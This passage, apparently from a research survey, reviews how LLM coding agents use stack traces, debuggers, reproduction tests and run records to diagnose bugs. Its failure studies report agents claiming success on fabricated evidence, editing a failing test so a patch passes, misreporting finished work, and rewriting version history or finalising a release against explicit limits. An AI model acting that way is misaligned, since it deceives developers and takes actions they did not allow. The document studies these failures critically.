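The feedback has to include a failing input. When a hidden test on LiveCodeBench failed, the model learned only that it had failed, so Adnan and Kuhn had no input to trace. For 27.8% of the tasks that the ordinary loop left unsolved, the code already passed all the public tests. In the new runs with a trace, the first attempts solved 11 tasks and all the later repairs solved only another 11. Adnan and Kuhn recommend fresh attempts in such cases.

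A model that has misunderstood the task needs more than a visible test input to repair its program. When Adnan and Kuhn counted only the public LiveCodeBench tests, for which the model saw the input and a trace, the share of tasks that passed barely changed (28.5% against 27.8%). They think competition programs fail more often because of a wrong method or a misread condition than because of a coding slip. This is plausible, but they didn't classify the failures to check it.

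Experiments with compilers and proofs suggest that error messages help with small, specific mistakes. In Krishnamurthi and Flatt's experiment, each program contained a single slip, and 854 of the 872 programs that the agent got past the type checker also passed every test. In Lean, the error message helped Qwen most when the proof used outdated syntax. On a vague task, the agent may instead misunderstand what the user wants, and then a trace can help only if a test already contains the right answer.

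Short feedback also tends to work better than long feedback. On every benchmark in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, providing the trace of one failing test led to more solved tasks than providing the traces of all failing tests. Haque and colleagues had GPT-4 condense each trace before using it, which raised the share of correct fixes in five of their six combinations. They also found that failed repairs had longer traces in two of the three collections, but this may be because harder bugs produce longer traces.

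The length of a trace also affects total token use. If a trace makes each call to the model ρ times as long, it saves tokens only if it reduces the number of calls by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/ρ. On BigCodeBench, including one trace made calls 15% longer, so it had to reduce their number by more than 13% to save tokens. It reduced them by 16%, and total token use fell by 3.9%. Including traces of all the failing tests raised total token use by 28.2%.

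The longest type-error messages worked best on average for Shplait, so shorter messages aren't always better. The longest messages listed only expressions involved in the conflict, whereas an execution trace records every step, including those that went right. The share of the text that concerns the fault probably matters more than its length. For a weaker model, the most harmful part of the prompt may be its own failed attempt, which Li and Li recommend leaving out.

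## Agents that reproduce the bug and gather their own evidence

An agent that knows only a symptom can often produce the missing error signal by making the program fail. In the web shop, it might read the export code, create a few orders, one without a shipping date, and call the export function. If Python then prints the `AttributeError` from line 27, the agent has the stack trace that the clerk never sent. It can also gather evidence that a pasted trace doesn't contain, for example by printing the whole order or rerunning the same script after the repair.

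A reproduction test is a test or script that triggers the reported bug. Users seldom supply one, so the agent has to write it from the report. If the agent misreads the report, the test may fail for an unrelated reason or check for the wrong behaviour.

### A model at the controls of a debugger

A debugger pauses a running program and lets the user inspect its variables, move through the active function calls and run the code line by line. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) lets GPT-4 issue debugger commands itself.

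In one example, a program draws five random samples from a set of marbles and should return five numbers. A correct check on the length of the list fails, and the stack trace ends there. The model printed the length, which was 150, and read the documentation of the sampling function. It then looked at the function that should have calculated the share of blue marbles and found that it returned the whole sample. That function had finished before the check ran, so it wasn't in the stack trace.

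Levin and colleagues tested the system on 22 faulty student programs, ten of which crashed and twelve of which failed an assertion. When the user asked only "why?", the model with the debugger explained and fixed the bug in 57% of runs, nearly twice its success rate with a stack trace and variable values but no debugger. The debugger helped with both kinds of failure, while the variable values helped mainly with crashes, because many assertions failed after the relevant steps had finished.

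Even with full access to the running program, the model succeeded more often when the user's question mentioned the expected behaviour, as in "Why am I not getting 3?". Success rose to 67% with such questions, and to 85% after a follow-up request to keep reasoning and provide a fix.

The model also tended to fix only the immediate cause of a crash. On eight larger C and C++ programs, 55% of its suggestions did this, while 36% fixed the root cause. When a program crashed on a missing value, for instance, the model typically suggested ignoring the value and carrying on. GPT-4 is long out of date, but any agent that treats the end of a crash as proof of a repair can still make this mistake.

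In these tests, the program was already failing when the model started work. An agent that starts from a bug report first has to reproduce the failure on its own.

### When reproduction decides the outcome

Meng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Agents for Automated Bug Fixing*, compared seven repair systems on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier version of SWE-bench. Between them, the systems solved 168 issues. After reading the records of the runs, the researchers concluded that 24 of these could be solved only by reproducing the bug. Most of the 24 reports described the problem very briefly, but 20 included code that an agent could turn into a script.

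In one SymPy issue, ByteDance's MarsCode Agent built a script from the reporter's example. The script failed when run but didn't show where the fault was, so the agent printed intermediate values at several points and narrowed the search until it found the fault.

The count of 24 comes from comparing complete systems that also differ in how they search code and choose patches, so reproduction may not have been the only reason for success in every case. The systems are also old, and a current model might solve some of these issues just by reading the code.

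Reproducing a bug can also distract an agent from better evidence in a clear report, though the support for this here is a single case. A Django issue mentioned the "Autoreloader", which pointed to a file called `autoreload.py`. Agentless, a system that doesn't reproduce bugs, followed the report's wording to the right function and repaired it. MarsCode Agent and another system, Honeycomb, reproduced the bug, followed the resulting output to the wrong cause and failed.

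Meng and colleagues warn that an incorrect reproduction can make the whole attempt fail. If the agent uses the same reproduction script to look for the fault and to judge the repair, the check can't reveal a mistake in the script. A script can also be correct but too narrow. One scikit-learn issue required consistent changes in two places about ten lines apart. Many systems changed only one and submitted the patch after it passed their own checks, such as a reproduction script.

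### Tests that cover part of an issue

*SWE-Doctor* examined this problem before building a repair system around reproduction tests. It took mini-swe-agent, which normally writes its own reproduction test, and replaced that step with one of three specialised test generators. It ran each version with GPT-5.4 on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and checked whether the generated tests passed with the developers' fix applied.

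| Source of the reproduction test | Bugs resolved | Tests that passed after the developers' fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 74 | not reported |
| e-Otter++ | 71 | 50 |
| Issue2Test | 71 | 42 |
| AssertFlip | 73 | 70 |

Between 30 and 58 of the 100 tests still failed on correctly repaired code. An agent that edits the program until such a test passes is pursuing the wrong goal. All three versions resolved two or three fewer of these bugs than the original agent.

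More surprisingly, even the tests that captured the bug hardly helped. Of those bugs, the three versions resolved one fewer, the same number and two more than the original agent. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that specialised generators do harm, only that a better test generator doesn't automatically lead to better repairs.

One explanation is that a valid test may cover only part of the issue. In one issue, Django's admin pages showed Chinese characters in stored data as escape codes, both in the editable form and in the read-only display, which use different code. The generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted a patch that left the display unchanged.

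The web shop example has the same problem, because a test that only checks whether the export finishes will pass even if the agent skips every unshipped order. The clerk's sentence about expected behaviour also requires a row for every order and an empty cell for every missing detail, and each of these requirements needs its own test.

### From failing tests to a diagnosis

SWE-Doctor therefore first has a model list every behaviour that the issue asks for. The model may include only what the issue supports, to keep it from inventing requirements. For each behaviour, the system finds the code most likely to be responsible and writes a test. It runs the test on the faulty program and revises the test until it fails for the intended reason. The system discards tests that fail before they reach the relevant code, for example because a software package is missing.

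Next, a debugging agent runs each test under Python's debugger. It can set breakpoints (places where the program should pause), move between function calls and print values. Starting from the failure, it works backwards and fills in a structured record. For the web shop, part of such a record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Symptom | `AttributeError` at line 27 of `export.py` |
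| Path of the failure | `load_orders` drops the date, and `format_row` later tries to use it |
| Values during the run | The order's status is "shipped", but `shipped_on` is `None` |
| Suspected location | `load_orders` |
| Suggested repair | Keep the date when loading the order |

The status contradicts the missing date, which shows that the fault lies earlier. The stack trace doesn't show this contradiction. The record also lists other code that a change might affect.

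A model could fill in this record by guessing from the source code, so the system rejects any diagnosis unless the agent has gathered evidence from a run. The agent can still misinterpret that evidence.

In the last stage, mini-swe-agent writes the patch. It receives the list of required behaviours, the suspected locations and the diagnoses. If the locations conflict, it has to weigh them against the issue and the code. Before submitting, it checks that the patch covers every behaviour on the list. The patch doesn't have to pass the generated tests.

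### What the diagnosis adds

The researchers compared the system with plain mini-swe-agent and with live-SWE-agent, which builds its own tools as it works. The averages cover five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Agent | Verified, 436 bugs | Cost per bug | Pro, 107 bugs | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Doctor | 75.7% | $0.43 | 59.4% | $0.64 |
| mini-swe-agent | 73.7% | $0.23 | 50.5% | $0.52 |
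| live-SWE-agent | 71.8% | $0.22 | 51.4% | $0.40 |

The system had the highest score with every model on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, its lead over mini-swe-agent ranged from 1 percentage point with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gain on Verified was much smaller, which may be because that benchmark leaves little room for improvement or because the models have memorized many of its fixes.

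The comparison doesn't control for extra computation, which can raise the success rate by itself. On Verified, the system cost almost twice as much as mini-swe-agent, so a second attempt by the simpler agent might have matched the 2-point gain. On Pro, it cost only 23% more, so extra computation is less likely to explain the 9-point gain. The system was also more consistent on Pro: in a test of 50 bugs with GPT-5.4-mini, it resolved 40% of the bugs in all five runs, compared with 24% for each of the other agents.

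The researchers removed one stage at a time on 50 bugs from Pro to see what each contributed. The full system resolved 28. Replacing the separate tests for each behaviour with a single test from one of the three generators lowered this to 23 or 24, and skipping the debugger lowered it to 24. Plain mini-swe-agent resolved 22.

They then divided the bugs by whether the generated tests passed after the developers' fix. Where the tests were valid, writing several of them raised the success rate from 53.3% to 60.0%, and adding the debugger brought no further gain. Where the tests were wrong, they didn't help on their own, but adding the debugger raised the rate from 40.6% to 53.1%. The paper describes this as a clear division of labour between the stages. These gains seem to be one extra repair among 15 bugs and four among 32, so the pattern is only suggestive.

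A wrong test can plausibly still lead to a useful diagnosis. Suppose the agent writes a test that expects the word "unknown" in the empty cell. The expectation is wrong, but the test still runs the export on an order without a date, and the debugger records what the program does with it. Only the recorded values are a grounding signal, because the expected result comes from the agent's own reading of the report. An agent is more likely to discover a misunderstanding if it uses a run to find out what the program does, and not just to confirm its patch.

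### Condensing what the program did

A complete trace of a run can contain far more calls than a model can usefully read, so *OrcaLoca* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) filters it. The system picks out suspicious names from the report, writes a script to reproduce the bug, and has a model judge from the output whether the script succeeded. It then records the calls and favours functions that are in the same file as a suspicious name or that a suspicious function called soon afterwards. A model scores the 25 best candidates, and the system keeps at most five.

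The full system found all the functions that needed changing in 65.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues. Yu and colleagues tested several of its parts separately but not the trace analysis, so it is unclear how much of that result came from watching the program run.

Feng and colleagues compared sources of information in their DEVLoRe system, using Java bugs that came with failing tests. For bugs confined to one method, the issue text was the best single source for finding the faulty method, identifying it in 43.6% of cases. Adding the stack trace raised this to 49.3%. The stack trace was the best single source for writing the repair, with a success rate of 27.0%. Combining the issue text, the stack trace and the recorded values of variables raised that rate to 43.1%, according to the paper's introduction (its abstract gives 56.0%). The system records values only in methods it has already identified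 as possibly faulty, because recording them everywhere would be too slow.

These results fit the idea that the sources help answer different questions, but the developers wrote the failing tests. An agent that has to write its own test can't count on getting such a reliable stack trace.

In *DAIRA* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a script to reproduce the bug and chooses which parts of the program to watch. A tracing tool records only the calls, return values and exceptions in those parts. If the record is too long, the agent narrows the selection and runs the script again. A model then turns the record into a short report with a call tree and an explanation of what each main function did.

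One of their examples is a Matplotlib bug in which plotting an empty list produced a misleading warning about numbers. Without the trace, the agent suspected the calling code, then a different check, and loaded large unrelated files. The trace showed that a function had classified the empty list as numeric, and the agent went straight to the right file. The program hadn't crashed, so an ordinary error report would have helped much less.

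Using Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DAIRA resolved 79.4% of SWE-bench Verified and mini-swe-agent resolved 75.8%. The two agents differ in more than the trace, so the 3.6-point gap may not be due to the trace alone.

Liu and colleagues chose a single recording over an interactive debugger because stepping through breakpoints multiplies the agent's steps and fills its context. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026) likewise objects that each low-level command requires another call to the model and returns only a fragment of the program's state. But an interactive debugger lets the agent choose its next observation based on the last one, which a fixed recording doesn't allow.

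That advantage is greatest when the agent already knows roughly where to look. *InspectCoder* (2025) gives a model a debugger for functions already known to be faulty, and leaves its use across whole repositories to future work. SWE-Doctor works across whole repositories, but narrows the search before starting the debugger.

### Does the user still need to supply a stack trace?

If an agent can reproduce the failure, it can get the stack trace itself, along with values that an ordinary trace omits. This is the best argument that capable agents no longer need a trace from the user. It also fits the experiment by Bruno and colleagues, in which removing the observed behaviour had no clear effect. A script that triggers the bug may even be more useful than a trace, because the agent can rerun it with different values and after the repair.

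But an agent that can produce a trace may not do so, or may produce the wrong one. The agents in the ORACLE-SWE experiment could run code, yet they still benefited from being given such information. The test generators in the SWE-Doctor study often produced tests that failed even on repaired code.

Finding the evidence also takes work, as the token use in the experiment by Lin and colleagues showed. In the ChatDBG experiments, the model used up to 12 debugger commands on a small student program, whereas a pasted stack trace might be ten lines long. If an agent has a limited number of steps, being given the trace could determine whether it finishes.

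Benchmarks also make reproduction look easier than it is. Every SWE-bench task comes with an environment where the project runs, and the hidden tests prove that the bug occurs there. Outside a benchmark, a failure may depend on private data, a particular machine or the timing of two requests. If SWE-Doctor can't get a diagnosis from any test, it falls back on the ordinary mini-swe-agent, and the extra work brings no benefit.

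*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes this limit in live databases. Its agent formed reasonable explanations, but didn't base them on the state of the database's locks, which make one operation wait while another uses the same data. A copy of the code doesn't contain those locks, and they may be gone a few seconds later. The paper also points out that most systems for diagnosing such incidents rely on evidence that engineers decided in advance to collect. If that evidence doesn't include the state of the locks, a stronger model can't reconstruct it.

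Even when an agent makes the program fail, it may have found a different bug from the one reported. In the web shop, it can crash the export by creating an order without a shipping date. But the clerk's export may have failed because a customer's name contained a character that the file couldn't store. The agent would then fix a real bug, see its test pass and leave the clerk's problem unsolved. The report "Export gives an error" contains no details that the agent could compare with its own crash. A stack trace from the shop's server would show that the two crashes differ, so it is useful even to an agent that can produce its own traces.

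## What the records of failed runs show

An agent given the right evidence may still not use it. The experiments so far mostly compare success rates, which don't show what happened during a run. Researchers therefore read trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps and what it saw after each one. In these records, agents often go wrong early, and many carry on even though their context contains evidence against their assumptions.

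### A message to the wrong colleague

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user management page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Alex. It then sent its question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex, and waited.

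For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Two earlier observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent never went back to check who had received the message. Waiting longer couldn't reveal the mistake, because a missing reply looks the same whether Alex is busy or never got the question.

The agent had also changed the account's name, so restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have removed the false belief but not restored the name.

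### Where a failure begins

That run is only an illustration. The paper's main analysis covers 95 other failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass messages to one another. The sample is small and contains little coding, since 88 of the runs come from two systems that answered research questions. Claude, a language model, labeled the runs by following written rules, and no people applied the same rules to test how reliable its labels were.

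Three other studies also looked for the point at which runs went wrong:

- Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. They combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, examined 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three repair tools had failed to solve. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and people did the labelling.
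- Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, studied 2,790 runs of agents that search the web and combine what they find into an answer. Language models proposed the errors, and experts checked them.

Each study defines the start of a failure differently:

| Study | What the annotators marked |
|---|---|
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure |
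| Zhao and colleagues | The error that determines the failure, which need not be the first error |
| Liu and colleagues | The step at which the critical failure emerged |
| Wang, Feng and colleagues | The earliest passage that commits to an unsupported or mistaken judgement affecting the answer |

Suppose an agent working on the web shop's code receives the report "Export gives an error". At step 2, it writes that the product export might be at fault. At step 5, it states this as a fact in its plan without having checked. It edits the product export at step 9 and submits a patch at step 20, but the error was in the order export, which is still broken.

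Wang, Feng and colleagues treat tentative guesses like the one at step 2 as normal exploration, so they would place the start of the error at step 5, where the agent commits to the guess. Wang, Wen and colleagues would probably choose step 5 too. The other two definitions leave more to the annotator, who might decide that the plan was still easy to change and that the edit at step 9 settled the outcome.

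For 88 of the 95 runs, people had already marked a decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude's label for the origin matched that step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Where it came earlier, the plan usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents only acted on it at the decisive step. Where it came later, the agents had mostly repaired the marked error and then failed because of another one.

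Language models are also poor at finding the first error. On 1,000 of the research runs, models that only read the record identified it in 10% to 16% of cases. A method that Wang, Feng and colleagues designed for this purpose achieved the best result, 24.1%. This is a reason to treat the labels in the study of 95 runs with caution, since Claude had to make a similar judgement about similar records.

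### Early errors and late signs

The median failed coding run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. Zhao and colleagues call a run "unrecoverable" from the point after which the agent made no successful correction, even if one was still possible.

There was usually less time to correct an error than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests. The median gap within a single run was one step. There was no gap in 39% of failed runs, but in 239 runs it lasted more than ten steps.

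One of their examples shows how an error can stay hidden. An agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was. The agent treated the lack of output as success and spent about the next 20 steps building the site in the wrong folder. It saw the message "not a git repository" only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake.

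In the study of 95 runs, faults entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from fault to symptom was 67% of the run. The second figure is less informative than it seems because Wang, Wen and colleagues define the symptom as the final wrong output or the end of the run, which comes late by definition. Signs of trouble often appeared well before that.

An unsupported commitment doesn't always lead to failure. Annotators found errors in 36.9% of the successful research runs, not counting mistakes the agent recovered from. An agent can guess right, or its error can be in a part of the work that doesn't affect the answer.

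### Assumptions, gaps in knowledge and vague tasks

The most common cause of decisive errors in the coding runs, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning an assumption about the task or the environment that the agent hadn't verified. Neglecting a stated requirement caused another 14.9%. Overall, Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9% of the errors to misuse of available information and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability. The share for misused information ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and agent program.

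Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about repair tools. They attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment.

Reviewers had screened the issues in SWE-bench Verified for clarity, and people had written the command-line tasks to go with fixed tests. Agents in these studies had fewer gaps to fill than an agent that reads only "Export gives an error", so neither result shows that vague requests are a minor cause of failure in ordinary use. The false premises show that agents make unfounded assumptions even when the task is fairly clear.

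Agents can also make a task vague for one another. In one system in the study of 95 runs, a manager agent assembles a team of specialists and gives them their assignment. About a fifth of that system's failed runs began to go wrong at this stage, mostly because the manager garbled the user's clear question or replaced it with a different one.

A missing requirement makes it harder to notice that an agent has gone off track. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judge whether it was already past recovery. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that were past recovery when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's main requirements. The share rose from 15% to 32% for runs that failed because of a false premise. It rose only from 38% to 42% for runs blocked by the environment, because those failures are visible in the agent's behaviour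 whatever the goal is.

Even with the requirements, the monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the run was past recovery. Its warnings were usually right (82% precision), but most came after the failure had become irreversible.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained an observation or message that contradicted the agent's mistaken belief or action before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence appeared before the agent went wrong. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 60 (88%), the agent had the evidence in its context but either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and continued unchanged (19 runs). One agent checking a list of gyms, for instance, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

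An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. No response completely removed the faulty belief or data, and only four removed part of it. One of the systems keeps a progress log that can detect loops. When it detected one, the agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

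Every run in the sample failed, so these figures need to be compared with figures from successful runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence, corrected its belief and succeeded, its run wouldn't be in the sample. The absence of any response that removed the faulty state is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how often agents recover in general.

Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs. In their data, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. The 92% must refer only to runs that contained a signal, since only 74% of successful runs did.

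Even the gap between 92% and 37% overstates how often agents ignore signals, because it also includes signals that came too late. In failed runs, a response counts only if it comes before the point of no recovery. That point came at about step 12, while the first visible sign came at about step 16, so many agents had nothing to respond to in time.

Still, the two studies agree that an error signal isn't enough to keep an agent on course. The agent also has to notice the signal and believe it, even when it contradicts something the agent has already written down as fact. The 41 runs with no mention of the evidence may be failures to notice, while the 19 in which an agent acknowledged it and carried on are closer to failures to believe.

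An agent can also believe a signal but draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one of the coding runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder under `/srv`. It used `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found", meaning only that the program wasn't installed. The agent then created the folder without `sudo`, but on the same line it tried to create a user group with `sudo`, and the message appeared again. The second command could run only if the first had succeeded, so the folder now existed. But the agent concluded that it had no permission and built the folder somewhere else. Listing the contents of `/srv` would have shown that the folder was already there.

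Liu and colleagues found related failures in software repair. Some agents looked at test output that was unchanged or plainly showed a failure, concluded that the repair had worked and submitted it. In one Django issue, the agent's patch failed its test, but the agent kept the patch and changed the test, arguing that the new version would "better match real Django usage".

Once a run became unrecoverable, detecting a problem often didn't help. In 24% of the failed coding runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after runs became unrecoverable. The agents had detected that something was wrong, but they kept the same diagnosis and made one plausible repair after another. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. This usually began when the run became unrecoverable or later,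 so it was more often a result of the failure than its cause.

Some agents fail without ignoring any evidence. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 12 SWE-bench Verified issues that needed only a small change in one file but that none of 19 agents solved. The best agents found the right file every time. In ten of the 12 cases, they misjudged where to make the change or how broad it should be, often treating the symptom and leaving its cause. The patches passed the agents' own tests, so those tests gave the agents no reason to reconsider.

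### What happens in everyday use

In ordinary work, developers often interrupt an agent that has misunderstood the task, which nobody does in a benchmark. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from 1,639 repositories. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and kept 16,118. People who checked a sample of these agreed that 93% of the sample was genuine.

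In 27% of the episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the developer had left an important gap in the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. Across all episodes, an underspecified request was a cause in 15%, and acting before gathering enough information was a cause in 11%. When the agent had misdiagnosed a technical problem, acting too early was a cause in 41% of cases. Some agents, for example, blamed a build failure on outdated cached files when the problem was in a single file.

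The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit instruction, so vague requests weren't the main problem. In 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature was finished when it still didn't work.

In 91.5% of the episodes with a recorded resolution, the developer had to object first. Agents corrected themselves in 3%. This figure is low partly because of the method, since an error that the agent fixes before anyone complains is not counted as an episode. The differences between kinds of error are more informative. For malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips, agents corrected about 20% themselves. (The paper gives this as a share of all such episodes, but that would be more self-corrections than the whole dataset contains, so it must refer to resolved ones.) Tang and colleagues point out that the command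 line often exposes such errors at once. This fits the experiments in which concrete error messages helped most with small, specific mistakes.

Agents do stop to ask in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons for the two kinds of stop were:

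| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |

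The second reason in the left-hand column, asking for a grounding signal, was more common than asking what the user meant. An agent should ask for such a signal when the failure occurs on a machine it can't reach.

These results look better than those from *Ambig-SWE*, where models almost never asked unless the prompt mentioned questions. Claude Code has a user who can reply, and Anthropic says it trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous. But the data don't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't. A third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, so in many of those cases the agent had evidently continued without something it needed. Anthropic also acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

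New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let it work without approving each action. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for problems.

Troubled sessions tend to end better when the user has more expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Among those with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 4% of novices' sessions and 15% of experts' sessions ended in success with firm evidence such as passing tests. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The pattern held when the company compared similar kinds of work of similar value. However, Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely users framed their directions and whether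 they corrected the agent. The result may therefore reflect clear instructions and timely corrections as much as knowledge.

Another way to judge an agent's work is to see whether people keep it. According to Tang and colleagues, the SWE-chat study of about 6,000 sessions found that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final version developers saved. Other researchers look at whether a project's maintainers accept or reject pull requests, which are proposed changes. Both measures show that a lot of work goes unused, but not that the agent misunderstood the task, since a developer may drop correct code when the plan changes.

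Lasting damage was rare in the recorded sessions. Of the 16,118 episodes, 90.5% led only to extra effort and lost trust, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer hadn't saved to it. In another, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Most of the 11 agents had crossed an explicit limit on what they were allowed to do, so a clearer task description might not have stopped them.

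### What a record can't show about cause

Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. However, a long run may not be a sign that the agent is going off track.

But harder tasks lead to both longer runs and more failures. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the result reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. Stronger agents may both work longer and succeed more often, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

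The same problem affects advice about how agents should work. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), which fits the finding that early answers go with worse results when instructions are split up. But each agent read for about the same number of steps whether the fix was large or small, so reading first may just be a habit of the stronger models, and making a weak model wait longer before editing might not help it.

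Even a complete record can differ from what the model saw. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, describe a session with OpenAI's Codex in which the surrounding program shortened the context to save space and left out the edits the agent had already made. The agent then drew up a new plan, as if it had just started. Someone reading the full log would see the edits and might conclude that the agent had ignored them.

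The surrounding program can also end a run, and people may then blame an agent for the failure. In many records of one multi-agent system, Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed that the run had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. The program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A search of all 58 runs of this system in the source data found the crash in 26, and 25 of those ended with such an answer. In 21 of the 25, the people who had labelled the data blamed an agent other than the coordinating one, usually the one that browsed the web. These crashes also affect the figures on unused evidence, because an agent can't act on evidence after its run has ended.

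Some causes can't be identified from the records. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in 27% of their episodes. When two people independently labelled the causes of the same 100 episodes, they agreed on only 65.

Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the problem in 74% of their runs. They didn't rerun any of them, so the estimate doesn't show that ignoring the evidence caused the failures. To test that, researchers would have to restart the runs just before the error, with and without a hint pointing out the evidence, and see whether the agent succeeds more often with the hint.

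Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test. They added a second agent that reviewed the first one's reasoning and could intervene, and tried the pair on 108 issues that the original agent had failed to solve. The pair solved 24 of them, and the reviewer had corrected a misreading of test output in six of those. But the researchers don't report how many issues the original agent would have solved on a second attempt. The reviewer's prompt also contained a list of typical mistakes compiled partly from these same failures. Some of the 24 successes may therefore come from the extra attempt or the tailored prompt.

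## Faults that raise no error, and error signals that mislead

In many of the recorded runs, the agent had evidence against its assumption and didn't use it. A fault that raises no error leaves no such evidence in the context unless the agent looks for it. An error signal can also mislead, because it may appear far from the fault, contradict what the user asked for, or contain text from an attacker.

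### A dashboard that is three million dollars off

Companies often calculate their figures in a data pipeline, a chain of tables that each draw on earlier ones. A mistake near the start can change every later table without raising an error. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests whether agents can trace such mistakes to their source, using 83 working data environments and a tool that inserts known faults into them. The agent learns only what has gone wrong further down the chain.

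In their main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the correct figure is $127 million. No test fails. The money passes through four tables:

1. `stg_fx_rates` holds the exchange rates.
2. `stg_payments` uses them to convert payments into dollars.
3. `fct_revenue` turns the payments into revenue.
4. `kpi_daily_revenue` supplies the dashboard.

A date in the first table is off by one day, so the pipeline converts each payment at the previous day's rate. The researchers also planted two false leads: a harmless table that draws on the payments, and an issue-tracker entry that wrongly attributes the error to the dashboard's query. An agent that trusted that entry might rewrite a correct query.

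None of these tables looks broken. Yesterday's exchange rate is a plausible number, and the payments and revenue tables agree because both depend on it. To find the fault, the agent has to compare the rate's date with the payment's date, which it will do only if it suspects the rate is old. The web shop's export, which writes every date one day early, has the same kind of fault.

### Correct answers and the evidence behind them

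Kwok and colleagues score the answer and the investigation separately. Each task has an accepted evidence path, the set of objects that connect the cause to the symptom. Evidence recall is the share of those objects that the agent inspected. A correct answer is "grounded" if recall is at least one half and unsupported otherwise.

In the exchange-rate example, the path consists of the first three tables. An agent that opens all three has a recall of 1. Another agent might read only the dashboard's table and a log, guess that the exchange rates are at fault, and be right. Its answer is unsupported. (The paper gives this agent a recall of one third, although by the definition it should be zero.)

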